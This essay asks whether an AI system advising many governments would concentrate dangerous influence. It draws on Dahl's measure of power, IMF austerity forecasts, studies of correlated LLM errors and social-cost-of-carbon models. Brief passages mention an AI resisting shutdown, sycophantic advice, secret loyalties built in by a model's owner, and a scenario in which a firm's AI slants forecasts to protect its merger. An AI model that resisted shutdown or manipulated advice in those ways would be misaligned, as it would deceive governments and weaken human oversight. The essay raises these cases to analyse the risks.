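# Would a powerful AI that advises governments worldwide concentrate dangerous influence?

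## What a global AI policy adviser would be, and how advice gives power

A global AI policy adviser would be an AI system whose recommendations on public policy, especially on climate and the economy, many governments follow. It would hold no office, and ministers and parliaments would still make the decisions. No such adviser exists yet, although some leaders already consult ordinary chatbots. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, cited Google's Gemini against his critics, according to *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* in The Business Times. The worry is that a more capable adviser would concentrate too much influence in the system itself, its owner or the few officials with access to it.

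Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described a version of this worry at a conference on bank capital rules on 22 July 2025, when an audience member asked what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he named three dangers. An enemy might get a superhuman AI first and attack with it. An AI might resist being switched off. Or the models might "accidentally take over the world", without rebellion or malice, because people come to rely on systems that are much smarter than they are and that they cannot understand.

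Altman gave the example of a US president who cannot do better than follow the recommendation of a future "ChatGPT-7", but cannot really understand it. He said that following it might be right in each case, yet society would still have handed over a large part of its decision-making. Altman sells this technology, and a few minutes later he told the same audience that government had to embrace it, so he was not arguing for keeping AI out of government.

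Altman took the pattern from chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person working with a program was for a while stronger than either alone. The program offered perhaps ten moves and the person picked one. Then the programs improved until the person only made the play worse. Altman recalled that the pair's advantage lasted two or three months. That figure is from memory and shouldn't be relied on, but the argument depends only on the order of events.

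The comparison with chess is also weaker because chess players agree on what winning is and the game shows within hours who judged better. People disagree about what a good result of a carbon tax would be, so a president who overrules the machine on how much coal miners should lose is choosing a different goal, not pursuing the same one less well. The results also take decades to arrive, so a president who wrongly trusted the machine might never find out. The disagreement about goals leaves more for people to do than Altman's story allows, but the delay makes the reliance he described harder to escape.

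ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer in text. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its answers, to give replies that people approve of. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report on AI in British government, describes LLMs as built "not to calculate, but to convince". This is half right, because the ratings reward answers that people accept, but LLMs can also calculate. Altman told an audience of bankers that an OpenAI model had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Governments still face a problem when they cannot check an LLM's answer, because they cannot tell whether it is correct or only convincing.

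### Influence without authority

An AI adviser's influence would depend on how many governments consult it, what they consult it about, and whether they can reject its recommendations. A system that advises one finance ministry on fuel duty would have little influence, but the same software would have far more if eighty governments consulted it about carbon prices, interest rates and budgets after letting their own economists go.

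These features come close to the way in which the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed to measure power. Dahl compared two probabilities: that someone does a thing when the powerful party acts, and that they do it anyway when that party does not act. For an adviser, the amount of influence would be

M = P(government adopts a measure, if the adviser recommends it) − P(government adopts it, if the adviser does not).

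In Dahl's example, the Senate votes for higher taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for them on television and 0.1 if he stays silent, so M is the difference, 0.3. To compare the power of two parties, we also need to know how many others respond to each and on what range of matters. Dahl found no valid way to combine these three quantities into one scale. So we cannot say whether an adviser that eighty governments follow half the time on a single tax has more power than one that a single government always follows on everything.

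The formula subtracts what would have happened anyway. Dahl gave the example of a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right without him. Similarly, a government may adopt every recommendation of a chatbot that merely fits its answers to what the user seems to want, a tendency that AI researchers call sycophancy. A high rate of adoption is therefore not enough to show influence, because one also has to know what the government would have done on different advice.

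Influence in this sense is separate from authority, the recognised right to take a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Authority* (2004) distinguishes the two by the kind of reason each gives. An expert's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a legitimate government's directive is a reason to do something. Most theorists hold that such a directive binds because of its source, whatever its content. Advice does not bind in this way, and an older version of the entry describes the layman as "free to take or not" what the expert offers.

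A government can lose its freedom to refuse advice without any change in the law. A minister defers to an adviser when he cannot judge a recommendation on its merits and follows it because of where it came from, as a citizen follows a statute. If the ministry has also lost the people who could do the work without the adviser, or cannot replace the adviser without unacceptable expense or disruption, it has become dependent, and its right to refuse has little practical value. Dahl imagined a company whose president announces every new policy and gets instant compliance. An investigator then notices that each policy first came to the president from the head of sales, whose influence would not appear on the organisation chart.

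### One carbon tax

Suppose the finance minister of a coal-burning, middle-income country asks the adviser what carbon tax to introduce. The country and the figures are invented. The adviser proposes three rates per tonne of carbon dioxide and scores each out of ten for how much it would cut emissions and how little it would burden households. It then ranks the rates by a weighted average of the two scores.

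| Tax per tonne | Emissions score | Household score | Equal weights | 70% on emissions | 70% on households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| $50 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| $120 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

The adviser recommends $50 if emissions and households get equal weight, $120 if emissions get most of the weight, and $20 if households do. The recommendation changes without anyone falsifying a number. The weighting is a political judgement about how much people should give up now for the sake of the climate, but it reaches the minister as a technical setting. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of AI in public administration, calls this "values laundering".

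The choice of evidence can change which option ranks first, just as the choice of weights can. The household scores above assume that the treasury keeps the revenue. If the adviser had drawn on studies of countries that return the revenue to households, the $120 tax might have scored 6 on the household measure instead of 2, and it would then have ranked first on equal weights, with 7.5.

The table also leaves out options, such as tradable permits, a closing date for the coal plants, or doing nothing. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, quoted in Mallinson (2024), a lecture on agenda setting, called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, remarked in Time's *Special Section* that a typical department presents its preferred option between two absurd ones, so that an ignorant president could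 please everyone by always picking the middle one. *Kissinger in the White House*, a hostile account by Landau in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that Kissinger himself struck immediate withdrawal from the list of options on Vietnam before it reached the National Security Council.

Chatbots make the same kind of selection whenever an official asks for a summary. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* lists the choices involved as what to show, what to omit and what to present as consensus. A minister can usually guess what the department wants and allow for it, but an LLM's selection depends on its training and on how the official happened to phrase the question. The official may not even realise that the LLM has left anything out.

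### Whose influence it would be

If the tax a government sets depends on how the AI adviser weighs competing goals, the influence may belong to the AI, to whoever controls it, or to the officials who have exclusive access to it.

The power belongs to the system itself when the direction of its advice came from training and neither the owner nor any official chose it. The system doesn't need ambitions to have this power. Dahl confined his concept to relations among people, so applying it to software stretches it, but his measure doesn't depend on intent, and the advice changes the tax whether or not anyone meant it to. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, allows that advice might favour the company that built the system because no one thought carefully about how training could skew it.

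The company might also do it on purpose. An owner who can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions can change the advice to every client government on the same day. It could also build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the interests of the users. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, a firm's systems draft most proposals for a government council and also evaluate the options. When the president wants to block the firm's merger, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the plan is quietly dropped. The market structure behind this scenario is real. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) notes that a small number of companies and countries control most of the computing power, talent and data that frontier AI needs. Dunn found officials in London uneasy about this because British ministries use models from the United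 States and China.

Exclusive access is an older kind of advantage. Kissinger ran the system through which cabinet members' proposals reached Nixon, and in Landau's account only one of Kissinger's more than 100 staff, his deputy, had any direct access to the president. An official who alone can question a superior AI adviser, and who decides which of its answers colleagues see, would have a similar advantage even without altering the advice.

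### When influence becomes dangerous

An adviser's influence is dangerous when it is large, unaccountable and hard to reverse, all at once. Large influence alone is not enough. Governments everywhere defer to weather forecasts that few ministers could reproduce, but few people fear the forecasters, because their mistakes are obvious by the next day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims that concentrated power leads to catastrophe has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Claims about much smaller harms should meet the same requirement.

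Accountability means that whoever makes a decision must explain it to people who can reject it or remove them. An adviser can easily avoid this. Kissinger claimed executive privilege when Congress wanted him to testify on the record, while the secretary of state, who did testify, had little to tell. Bertsou and colleagues, in a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compare rule by experts with decisions by algorithm. They say both promise efficient, evidence-based results, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question. A minister who says only that the model recommended a decision has not explained it, and voters cannot remove the model.

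The literature on AI and power mostly discusses irreversible outcomes more drastic than reliance on an adviser. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reserves the word "extreme" for a small group that severely disempowers most people in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". 80,000 Hours imagines economies and armies so automated that strikes and uprisings lose their force. Advice alone does not bring that about. An adviser's influence would become hard to undo through technological dependency, which Stead and Hobbs also list, in which the alternatives disappear. For example, a ministry might stop replacing economists who retire. Competition would help, and 80,000 Hours accepts that power may stay spread out if many firms sell equally good systems. But switching suppliers requires someone in the ministry who can tell good advice from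 bad.

### The case for having one

The strongest argument for a global adviser is that some governments have very little expert advice now. Asked about developing countries at the Federal Reserve, Altman said that for many people there the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is no doctor, and that he expected AI to be a "deeply level-setting phenomenon". He was talking about medicine and finance, but the same point applies to a small treasury with three economists that must negotiate with creditors who have hundreds. But the states with the most to gain are also the least able to check the advice or do without it.

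Shared advice can also help states act together. In his *Introduction* to a set of studies on "epistemic communities", Haas (1992) argued that these networks of experts, who share beliefs about causes and a policy aim, help governments work out what their own interests are. In one case, the protection of the ozone layer, experts framed the problem for negotiators and identified specific policies for states to adopt. An adviser that gave every government the same account of climate damage might do something similar. However, Haas noted that the distribution of power among states still affected what experts could achieve. One of the studies, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, also found that experts could agree only in areas that were not politically contested. Carbon taxes are contested, so this limit would apply to advice on them.

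The remaining hope is for less partisan analysis. Altman thought that a well-built AI could be "a significant debiasing force", because a model told to ignore a given factor generally will. He was answering a question about credit scoring, which he called far outside his expertise, and a model that obeys an instruction to leave out a bias will presumably also obey an instruction to put one in. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* makes a more modest and better proposal, which is for the system to set out the trade-offs and show who wins and loses under each policy, and for democratic institutions to make the choice. In the invented carbon-tax case, the minister would get the whole table, with all three weightings, instead of the words "we recommend $50".

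Whether real advisers work that way is an empirical question. There is no global AI adviser to observe, so the evidence has to come from its closest human and artificial counterparts. We can compare them by asking the same five questions about each.

- Who asks? This covers the number of governments, the matters on which they seek advice, and whether they could manage without it.
- Who can change the advice? The answer identifies who holds the influence, and sometimes it is nobody.
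- How far did decisions move? Adoption alone does not settle this, because the government might have done the same thing anyway.
- Who could check it? A right to inspect the advice counts for little without the data, the skill and the time to use it.
- How was an error corrected? It matters who noticed the error, how long that took, and whether the people who had borne the cost got anything back.

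## The IMF's austerity forecasts: one adviser wrong in many countries at once

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the closest thing the world has to a global policy adviser. Its economists visit almost all of its 191 member countries, usually once a year, to discuss the budget, the banks and the exchange rate with local officials, and then write a report with recommendations. The Fund cannot pass a country's budget. Twice a year it also publishes growth forecasts for the whole world in its *World Economic Outlook*. Its staff answer to an executive board on which countries vote roughly in proportion to the money they have paid in, so the United States has the most votes.

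A government that does not need money can ignore the IMF's report, but one that has run out of other lenders cannot. The IMF pays out most of its loans in instalments and ties them to policy steps, some of which the government must take before the Fund approves the loan. The government also commits to numerical targets and sets out the whole programme in a letter of intent, so on paper the policy is its own. Guidelines from the IMF's legal department include fiscal policy, meaning taxes and public spending, among the core areas for such conditions.

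An AI adviser would have no money to lend, so it could not pressure governments the way the IMF can pressure its borrowers. A closer comparison is with governments that receive only the IMF's forecasts and advice, as most European governments did after 2010.

### The multiplier error

After the financial crisis of 2008, many European governments had large deficits and planned to reduce them by spending less or taxing more. Economists call this fiscal consolidation, and its opponents call it austerity. How much it hurts the economy depends on the fiscal multiplier, the change in a country's output (GDP) for each unit of change in government spending or taxes. Cutting spending by €1 billion lowers GDP by €500 million if the multiplier is 0.5, and by €1.5 billion if it is 1.5. With the higher multiplier, the government also loses more of the saving, because people who earn less pay less tax.

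In 2010 economists disagreed about how large the multiplier was. Some policymakers thought budget cuts would restore confidence and do little harm. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, told the newspaper *Libération* that it was a mistake to see austerity as a threat to growth. Others expected cuts to do more harm than usual. Central banks normally cushion cuts by lowering interest rates, but rates were already close to zero. Many households and firms also could not borrow, so they had to spend less as soon as their income fell.

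Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, compared the Fund's forecasts with what then happened. Olivier Blanchard was the Fund's chief economist, and Daniel Leigh worked in his research department. They took the forecasts of April 2010 for 26 European economies and estimated the equation

growth forecast error = α + β × planned consolidation + ε.

The forecast error is a country's actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus the growth that the Fund had predicted. Planned consolidation is the improvement in the budget balance that the Fund expected over the same two years, as a percentage of GDP and excluding the effects of the business cycle. ε is the part of the error that planned consolidation does not explain. If the forecasters had used the right multiplier, their forecasts would already have included the damage from consolidation, and β would be zero.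 Blanchard and Leigh estimated β at −1.095, with a standard error of about 0.26. Planned consolidation alone explained half of the variation in the forecast errors.

If a country planned cuts of 3% of GDP, its GDP came out about 3.3% lower relative to forecast (3 × 1.095) than that of a country that planned no cuts. Adding the equation's constant (α = 0.775) makes the predicted error −2.5 percentage points, which would have turned a forecast of 2% growth over two years into a fall of 0.5%. The Fund's models contain no single multiplier, so Blanchard and Leigh could only guess what the forecasters had assumed. If the assumed multiplier was 0.5, the real one was about 1.6, and the cuts reduced GDP by 4.8% instead of 1.5%.

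Blanchard and Leigh found a β close to zero for forecasts the Fund made between 1997 and 2008, and no error of this kind for 14 emerging economies outside Europe in 2010 and 2011. Both findings fit their explanation that the multiplier rose where interest rates had reached zero and credit was scarce, which happened in many rich countries at the same time. A finance minister who trusted the Fund because of its past accuracy had good reason to, but still got a bad forecast.

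It is much harder to say how much the advice changed what governments did. Only five of the 26 countries (Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Portugal and Romania) had IMF loan programmes in 2010 or 2011. The forecasts for the other 21 contained nearly the same error, with a β of −0.812, but those governments made their plans without the Fund's conditions, and some of their leaders may have agreed with Trichet anyway. Even in Greece the Fund's influence is unclear, because a government that nobody else would lend to would have had to cut without the Fund too, perhaps faster. By Dahl's measure, which subtracts what would have happened anyway, an adviser can be badly wrong in many countries and still have little influence on them.

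### How the Fund found its own mistake

Blanchard and Leigh first published the result in October 2012 in the *World Economic Outlook*, which had carried the faulty forecasts two and a half years earlier. They later put their data and code online, apart from one confidential series, so that anyone could repeat the calculation. Few advisers do as much, but the correction came after the two years that the forecasts covered. Forecasters had also underestimated the rise in unemployment, and the correction did not compensate the people who had lost their jobs.

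Forecasts made later, in 2012, were better, with a β of −0.36, which may mean that the forecasters had learned or that the multiplier had fallen. CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, judged that the work had clearly influenced the policy debate, and possibly some countries' policies. Blanchard and Leigh rejected the conclusion that governments should avoid consolidation altogether, because governments have to consider more than its short-term effect on growth.

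According to CPB, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that makes its own forecasts, held that Blanchard and Leigh's result depends on including Greece. The OECD gave more weight to a different forecasting mistake, the assumption that the euro crisis would soon ease. The Financial Times objected that a few extreme cases might drive the result, and that it was weaker for forecasts made in 2011. Blanchard and Leigh conceded the point about 2011, but they still got −0.776 after dropping Germany and Greece, which had the largest policy changes. That figure would mean an unexpected loss of 2.3% for the country with cuts of 3%.

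Other critics pointed to later events, such as the rise in governments' borrowing costs. This objection is weaker because slow growth can push borrowing costs up, so a calculation that holds them constant leaves out part of the damage it is meant to measure. The error looks real for Europe in 2010, though its exact size is debatable.

The method worked only because some of the 26 governments planned deep cuts and others hardly any, since β comes from comparing them. If all of them had followed one adviser's recommendation to cut by 3% of GDP, they would all have missed their forecasts by similar amounts. Comparing countries would not have shown that the cuts were responsible, and the Fund could have blamed the world economy. A global AI adviser that governments followed closely would remove this kind of evidence about its own mistakes.

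### What a shared adviser does to the average error

Suppose 100 countries each have their own adviser, and each adviser's growth forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, forecasts that are too high partly offset those that are too low, and the average error across the countries has a standard deviation of only 2/√100 = 0.2 points. If all the countries use the same adviser and it makes the same error everywhere, the errors don't offset each other, and the standard deviation of the average error stays at 2 points.

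Sharing an adviser doesn't make each country's own forecast worse, because the typical error is 2 points with or without a shared adviser. The harm comes from the countries' effects on one another. A country that cuts too deeply by mistake can normally still sell to neighbours that have not, but if they have made the same mistake, they are buying less too. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) analyses a similar problem in farming, where one system's error can lead many farms to use too much fertiliser at once. It assumes that the cost rises with the square of the total imbalance. On that assumption, this part of the damage would be a hundred times as large with a shared adviser, since 2² is 4 and 0.2² is 0.04.

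A shared adviser may still be worth having if it is more accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical study of algorithms in fields such as hiring and lending, concludes that using one algorithm everywhere is less of a problem than critics suppose, and warns against relying on a quick analogy with crop failure. If the shared adviser's error were 1 point instead of 2, every country would get a better forecast, even though the average error would be 1 instead of 0.2. Whether that is better overall depends on how much one country's mistake worsens another's. For budget cuts in countries that trade heavily with each other, the effect could be large.

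Governments could also consult several advisers. If each of N advisers has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of their forecasts has an error with variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

With independent advisers the variance would be σ²/N. The number of independent advisers that would do equally well is therefore

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

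*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. Five advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent advisers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

| Correlation r | 5 advisers count as | 100 advisers count as | Upper limit |
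|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The same arithmetic applies if each government uses one adviser instead of averaging several. If five suppliers each served 20 of the 100 countries and r was 0.5, the average error across the 100 countries would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 2 for a single supplier.

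The formula covers only errors that scatter around the truth. If all the advisers err in the same direction, as happened in 2010, averaging does not remove the shared bias. Blanchard and Leigh ran their test on forecasts by the European Commission, the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private forecaster, as well as the Fund's, and the coefficients ranged from −1.1 to −0.4. A minister who had asked for a second opinion would have got the same kind of error, though in some cases a smaller one.

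### Would several AI advisers be independent?

Companies train LLMs on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models may well make the same mistakes. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, imagines several governments whose AI systems all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war. Researchers have since measured how often LLMs actually make the same mistakes.

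*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two LLMs that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 LLMs and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 LLMs and 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Governments that each bought the best system available would therefore tend to get advice with similar mistakes.

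The formula needs r, the correlation of errors over all questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. These percentages cover only the questions that both models get wrong, so they cannot be used as r. Suppose that two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If they fail independently, both are wrong on 4% of questions, but they could choose the same wrong answer every time. Their agreement would then be 100% although their failures are uncorrelated. If they fail on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong answers, their agreement is zero although their failures are perfectly correlated.

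Kim and colleagues also measured such a correlation in an experiment. They had 20 LLMs rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the combinations. The differences between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. How well a résumé fits a job is partly a matter of opinion, so some of this shared error may be a shared disagreement with the human raters.

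Numerical estimates are closer to an economist's work. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 15 small, openly available models 529 estimation questions, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. They also had copies of the same model debate their answers. After three rounds, the spread of the answers had shrunk by 93%, but their shared error was unchanged. If larger models behave the same way, a government should not be much reassured when a panel of AI advisers reaches agreement by discussion.

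Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had old versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77, but this does not show that the models have the same faults. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so whenever an event happens, every forecaster errs in the same direction. If two people picked probabilities at random for events that happen half the time, their errors would correlate at 0.75. Spiro also found no clear evidence that human forecasts on the site moved towards the models' after ChatGPT appeared. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and the human forecasters had little reason to defer to the models, which were less accurate than they were.

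*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested more recent systems. Among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, the correlation between two models' wrong answers averaged 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. These pairwise correlations understate how often all the models fail together. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so a vote among them could not have produced the right answer. The pairwise correlations predicted fewer than half as many of these shared failures.

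A vote can also fail when one of the advisers is right. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

| Study | Task | r | Five advisers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Rating résumés | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.5 |
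| Spiro | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Chen | Answering test questions | 0.38 to 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.0 |

Some pairs of models differ much more than these averages suggest. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), errors correlated at 0.90 across 62 tasks within a cluster of eight models, but at only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4, though only third in accuracy, was the hardest model to replace in a combined forecast because its predictions differed from the others'. Buying from several suppliers could therefore help if the buyer first measures how much their systems differ.

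Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the question sets used by Kim and colleagues (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers), adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from how many models failed, so a mistake that all models share looks the same as a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the resemblance appeared only after they added other companies' models.

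When a government averages several advisers, their shared error stays in the average whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If a question is hard for everyone, human economists will get it wrong too, as they did with the multiplier in 2010. If the error comes from the models' common training, one independent human adviser would help more than a fifth AI.

### Similar lists of options

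All these tests had a correct answer, an outcome or a human rating to compare with, but much policy advice has none. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 LLMs, 25 of which it describes in detail, on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' chatbot queries. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts, and the average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

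Answers to the same request will always resemble each other somewhat, because they are about the same thing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so shared subject matter does not explain the whole effect. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so how people would score is unknown. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river, and the rest contained many rarer ideas.

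Two texts can resemble each other closely and still recommend opposite policies, so this kind of similarity doesn't measure how often advice is wrong. It matters more for which options a minister hears about. If five AI advisers all begin with a carbon tax, the minister may mistake this for five independent opinions in its favour and may never hear about tradable permits. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers, so an official who thinks to ask for unusual options can get them.

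## The price of carbon: how a few models came to steer climate policy

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the total worldwide harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to judge whether a climate rule is worth its cost. Suppose a fuel-economy standard would prevent a million tons of emissions and cost drivers and carmakers $100 million. The standard fails the test if the social cost of carbon is $51 a ton but passes easily if it is $190. US agencies have used both figures since 2021.

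US federal agencies began regularly estimating the cost of carbon emissions in 2008, after a federal court sent back a fuel-economy rule that had ignored the value of lower emissions. The court held that this value was "certainly not zero" but did not say what it was. According to the Interagency Working Group's *Technical Support Document* (2021), officials from many departments formed the group in 2009 to agree on values that every agency could use, and in 2010 they averaged the results of three economic models. The models were William Nordhaus's DICE, Chris Hope's PAGE and Richard Tol's FUND, all built in the early 1990s or just before.

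None of the three economists had authority over any regulation, but their models influenced many. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 60 major US regulations whose analysis used the figure, and names Germany, Canada and Mexico among the other countries whose environmental agencies use it. Averaging the three models' results could not remove errors they shared, and the group ran all three with the same assumptions about population, economic growth, emissions and the climate's sensitivity.

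### How DICE prices a ton

DICE is the most widely used of these models. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe its latest version, DICE-2023. It treats the world as a single economy that makes a single product, and it calculates emissions from the amount produced:

emissions = (emissions per unit of output × output + emissions from land use) × (1 − μ).

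Here μ is the share of emissions that climate policy prevents, currently about 5%. Next, the model works out how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and how much heat it traps. Each doubling of the concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. The third step turns warming into lost output:

share of output lost = 3.1% × (warming / 3 °C)².

In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, the world loses about 1.4% of its output at 2 °C of warming, 3.1% at 3 °C and 7% at 4.5 °C. The 3.1% has three parts: 1.6% from published studies, 1% for tipping points in the climate system, and 0.5% for their own judgement of what the studies leave out. The total is almost twice as large as in the 2016 version. When they used a different published estimate, a 9% loss at 3 °C, the social cost of carbon for a ton emitted in 2020 rose from $66 in their baseline run to $124.

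In the last step, the model converts each future loss into today's money and adds them up. The social cost of carbon is how much one extra ton of carbon dioxide adds to this total.

### The discount rate

Economists value a future loss at less than the same loss today, and the discount rate r sets how much less. A loss of D dollars in t years is worth

D / (1 + r)^t

today. At 3%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $52, because $52 invested at 3% would grow to $1,000 by then. At 2% it is worth $138. Carbon dioxide goes on causing damage for centuries, so the choice of rate has a large effect on the result. The right-hand column shows what DICE-2023 gives for a ton emitted in 2020.

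| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 | $485 |
| 2% | $138 | $176 |
| 3% | $52 | $87 |
| 4% | $20 | $49 |
| 5% | $8 | $32 |

The usual way to choose the rate is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + η × g.

The first term, ρ, is the pure rate of time preference, which measures how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

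Nordhaus and the British economist Nicholas Stern disagreed about these numbers. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports that DICE assumed a ρ of about 1.5%, while Stern argued on ethical grounds for about 0.1%. At 1.5%, the welfare of someone alive in 100 years counts 23% as much as ours, and at 0.1% it counts 90% as much. Nordhaus set η at 2 in the 2007 version of DICE and at 1.45 in the 2016 version, while Stern used 1.

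If consumption grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's 2016 values give a rate of 1.5 + 1.45 × 2 = 4.4%, which makes the $1,000 of damage worth $13 today. Replacing only his ρ with Stern's lowers the rate to 3% and raises the value to $52. Using Stern's η as well lowers the rate to 2.1% and raises the value to $125, more than nine times the first figure for the same climate damage.

Nordhaus wanted a discount rate consistent with what investors earn in markets, and Stern wanted one he could defend to future generations. Market returns are evidence of how people trade off their own present and future, but people born in 2100 will have had no part in today's markets. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) calls the discount rate "a choice made by researchers" that implies a position on how to share income between generations. It is an embedded value choice, like the weighting of emissions against households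 in the invented carbon-tax case.

Economists do not agree on the discount rate either. In a survey of experts that *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* cites, the median answer was 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. *Meta-emulation* (2025) finds that published estimates of the social cost of carbon assume more impatience than three outside sources support. A government could also survey the public. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) calculates a separate social cost of carbon for each of 79,272 survey respondents from their own attitudes to time and risk.

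Some settings with a large effect are factual rather than moral. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a riskless return of 2% and add 2.5 points because they assume that investments in cutting emissions share about half the risk of the economy as a whole. They say the evidence for this assumption is thin. A minister who saw only the resulting 4.5% could not tell which part rests on uncertain evidence and which on a view about what we owe our descendants.

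### From $51 to $190

In February 2021 the Interagency Working Group recommended interim values for the social cost of carbon. The most commonly cited became $51 a ton, at a discount rate of 3%. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the old models and gave $190 a ton at 2%. Both figures are for emissions in 2020.

We can separate the two changes because both reports also give a result at a 2.5% discount rate, which is $76 with the old models and $120 with the new ones. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% in the old models adds $25. Switching to the new models adds $44, and lowering the rate again to 2% adds $70. The discount rate therefore accounts for $95 of the $139 increase, or about two thirds.

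This split is approximate because the Interagency Working Group held its discount rate constant, while EPA's starts at 2.5% and then varies with economic growth. Part of the $44 may therefore also come from discounting. Rennert and colleagues, whose damage estimates EPA averaged with two other sets, attribute 74% of their increase to the lower discount rate. But they measure that increase from the estimate in the 2016 version of DICE, which is also $44, rather than from the official $51.

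EPA had evidence for the change. It based its new discount rates on inflation-adjusted interest rates, which had fallen over several decades. But interest-rate data can't show whether the discount rate should come from markets or from an ethical argument like Stern's.

### Other choices inside the number

Discounting is the most famous of these choices, but how to value a death is another important one. Rennert and colleagues value a death in the United States at $10.05 million and a death elsewhere in proportion to the country's income per person. In a country with a tenth of American income, a death counts for about $1 million. Deaths related to temperature make up $90 of their $185 total. Economists defend the method by arguing that poorer people can pay less to reduce a risk. But it also determines how much each person's life counts, and few people who read a regulation on refrigerators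 would notice.

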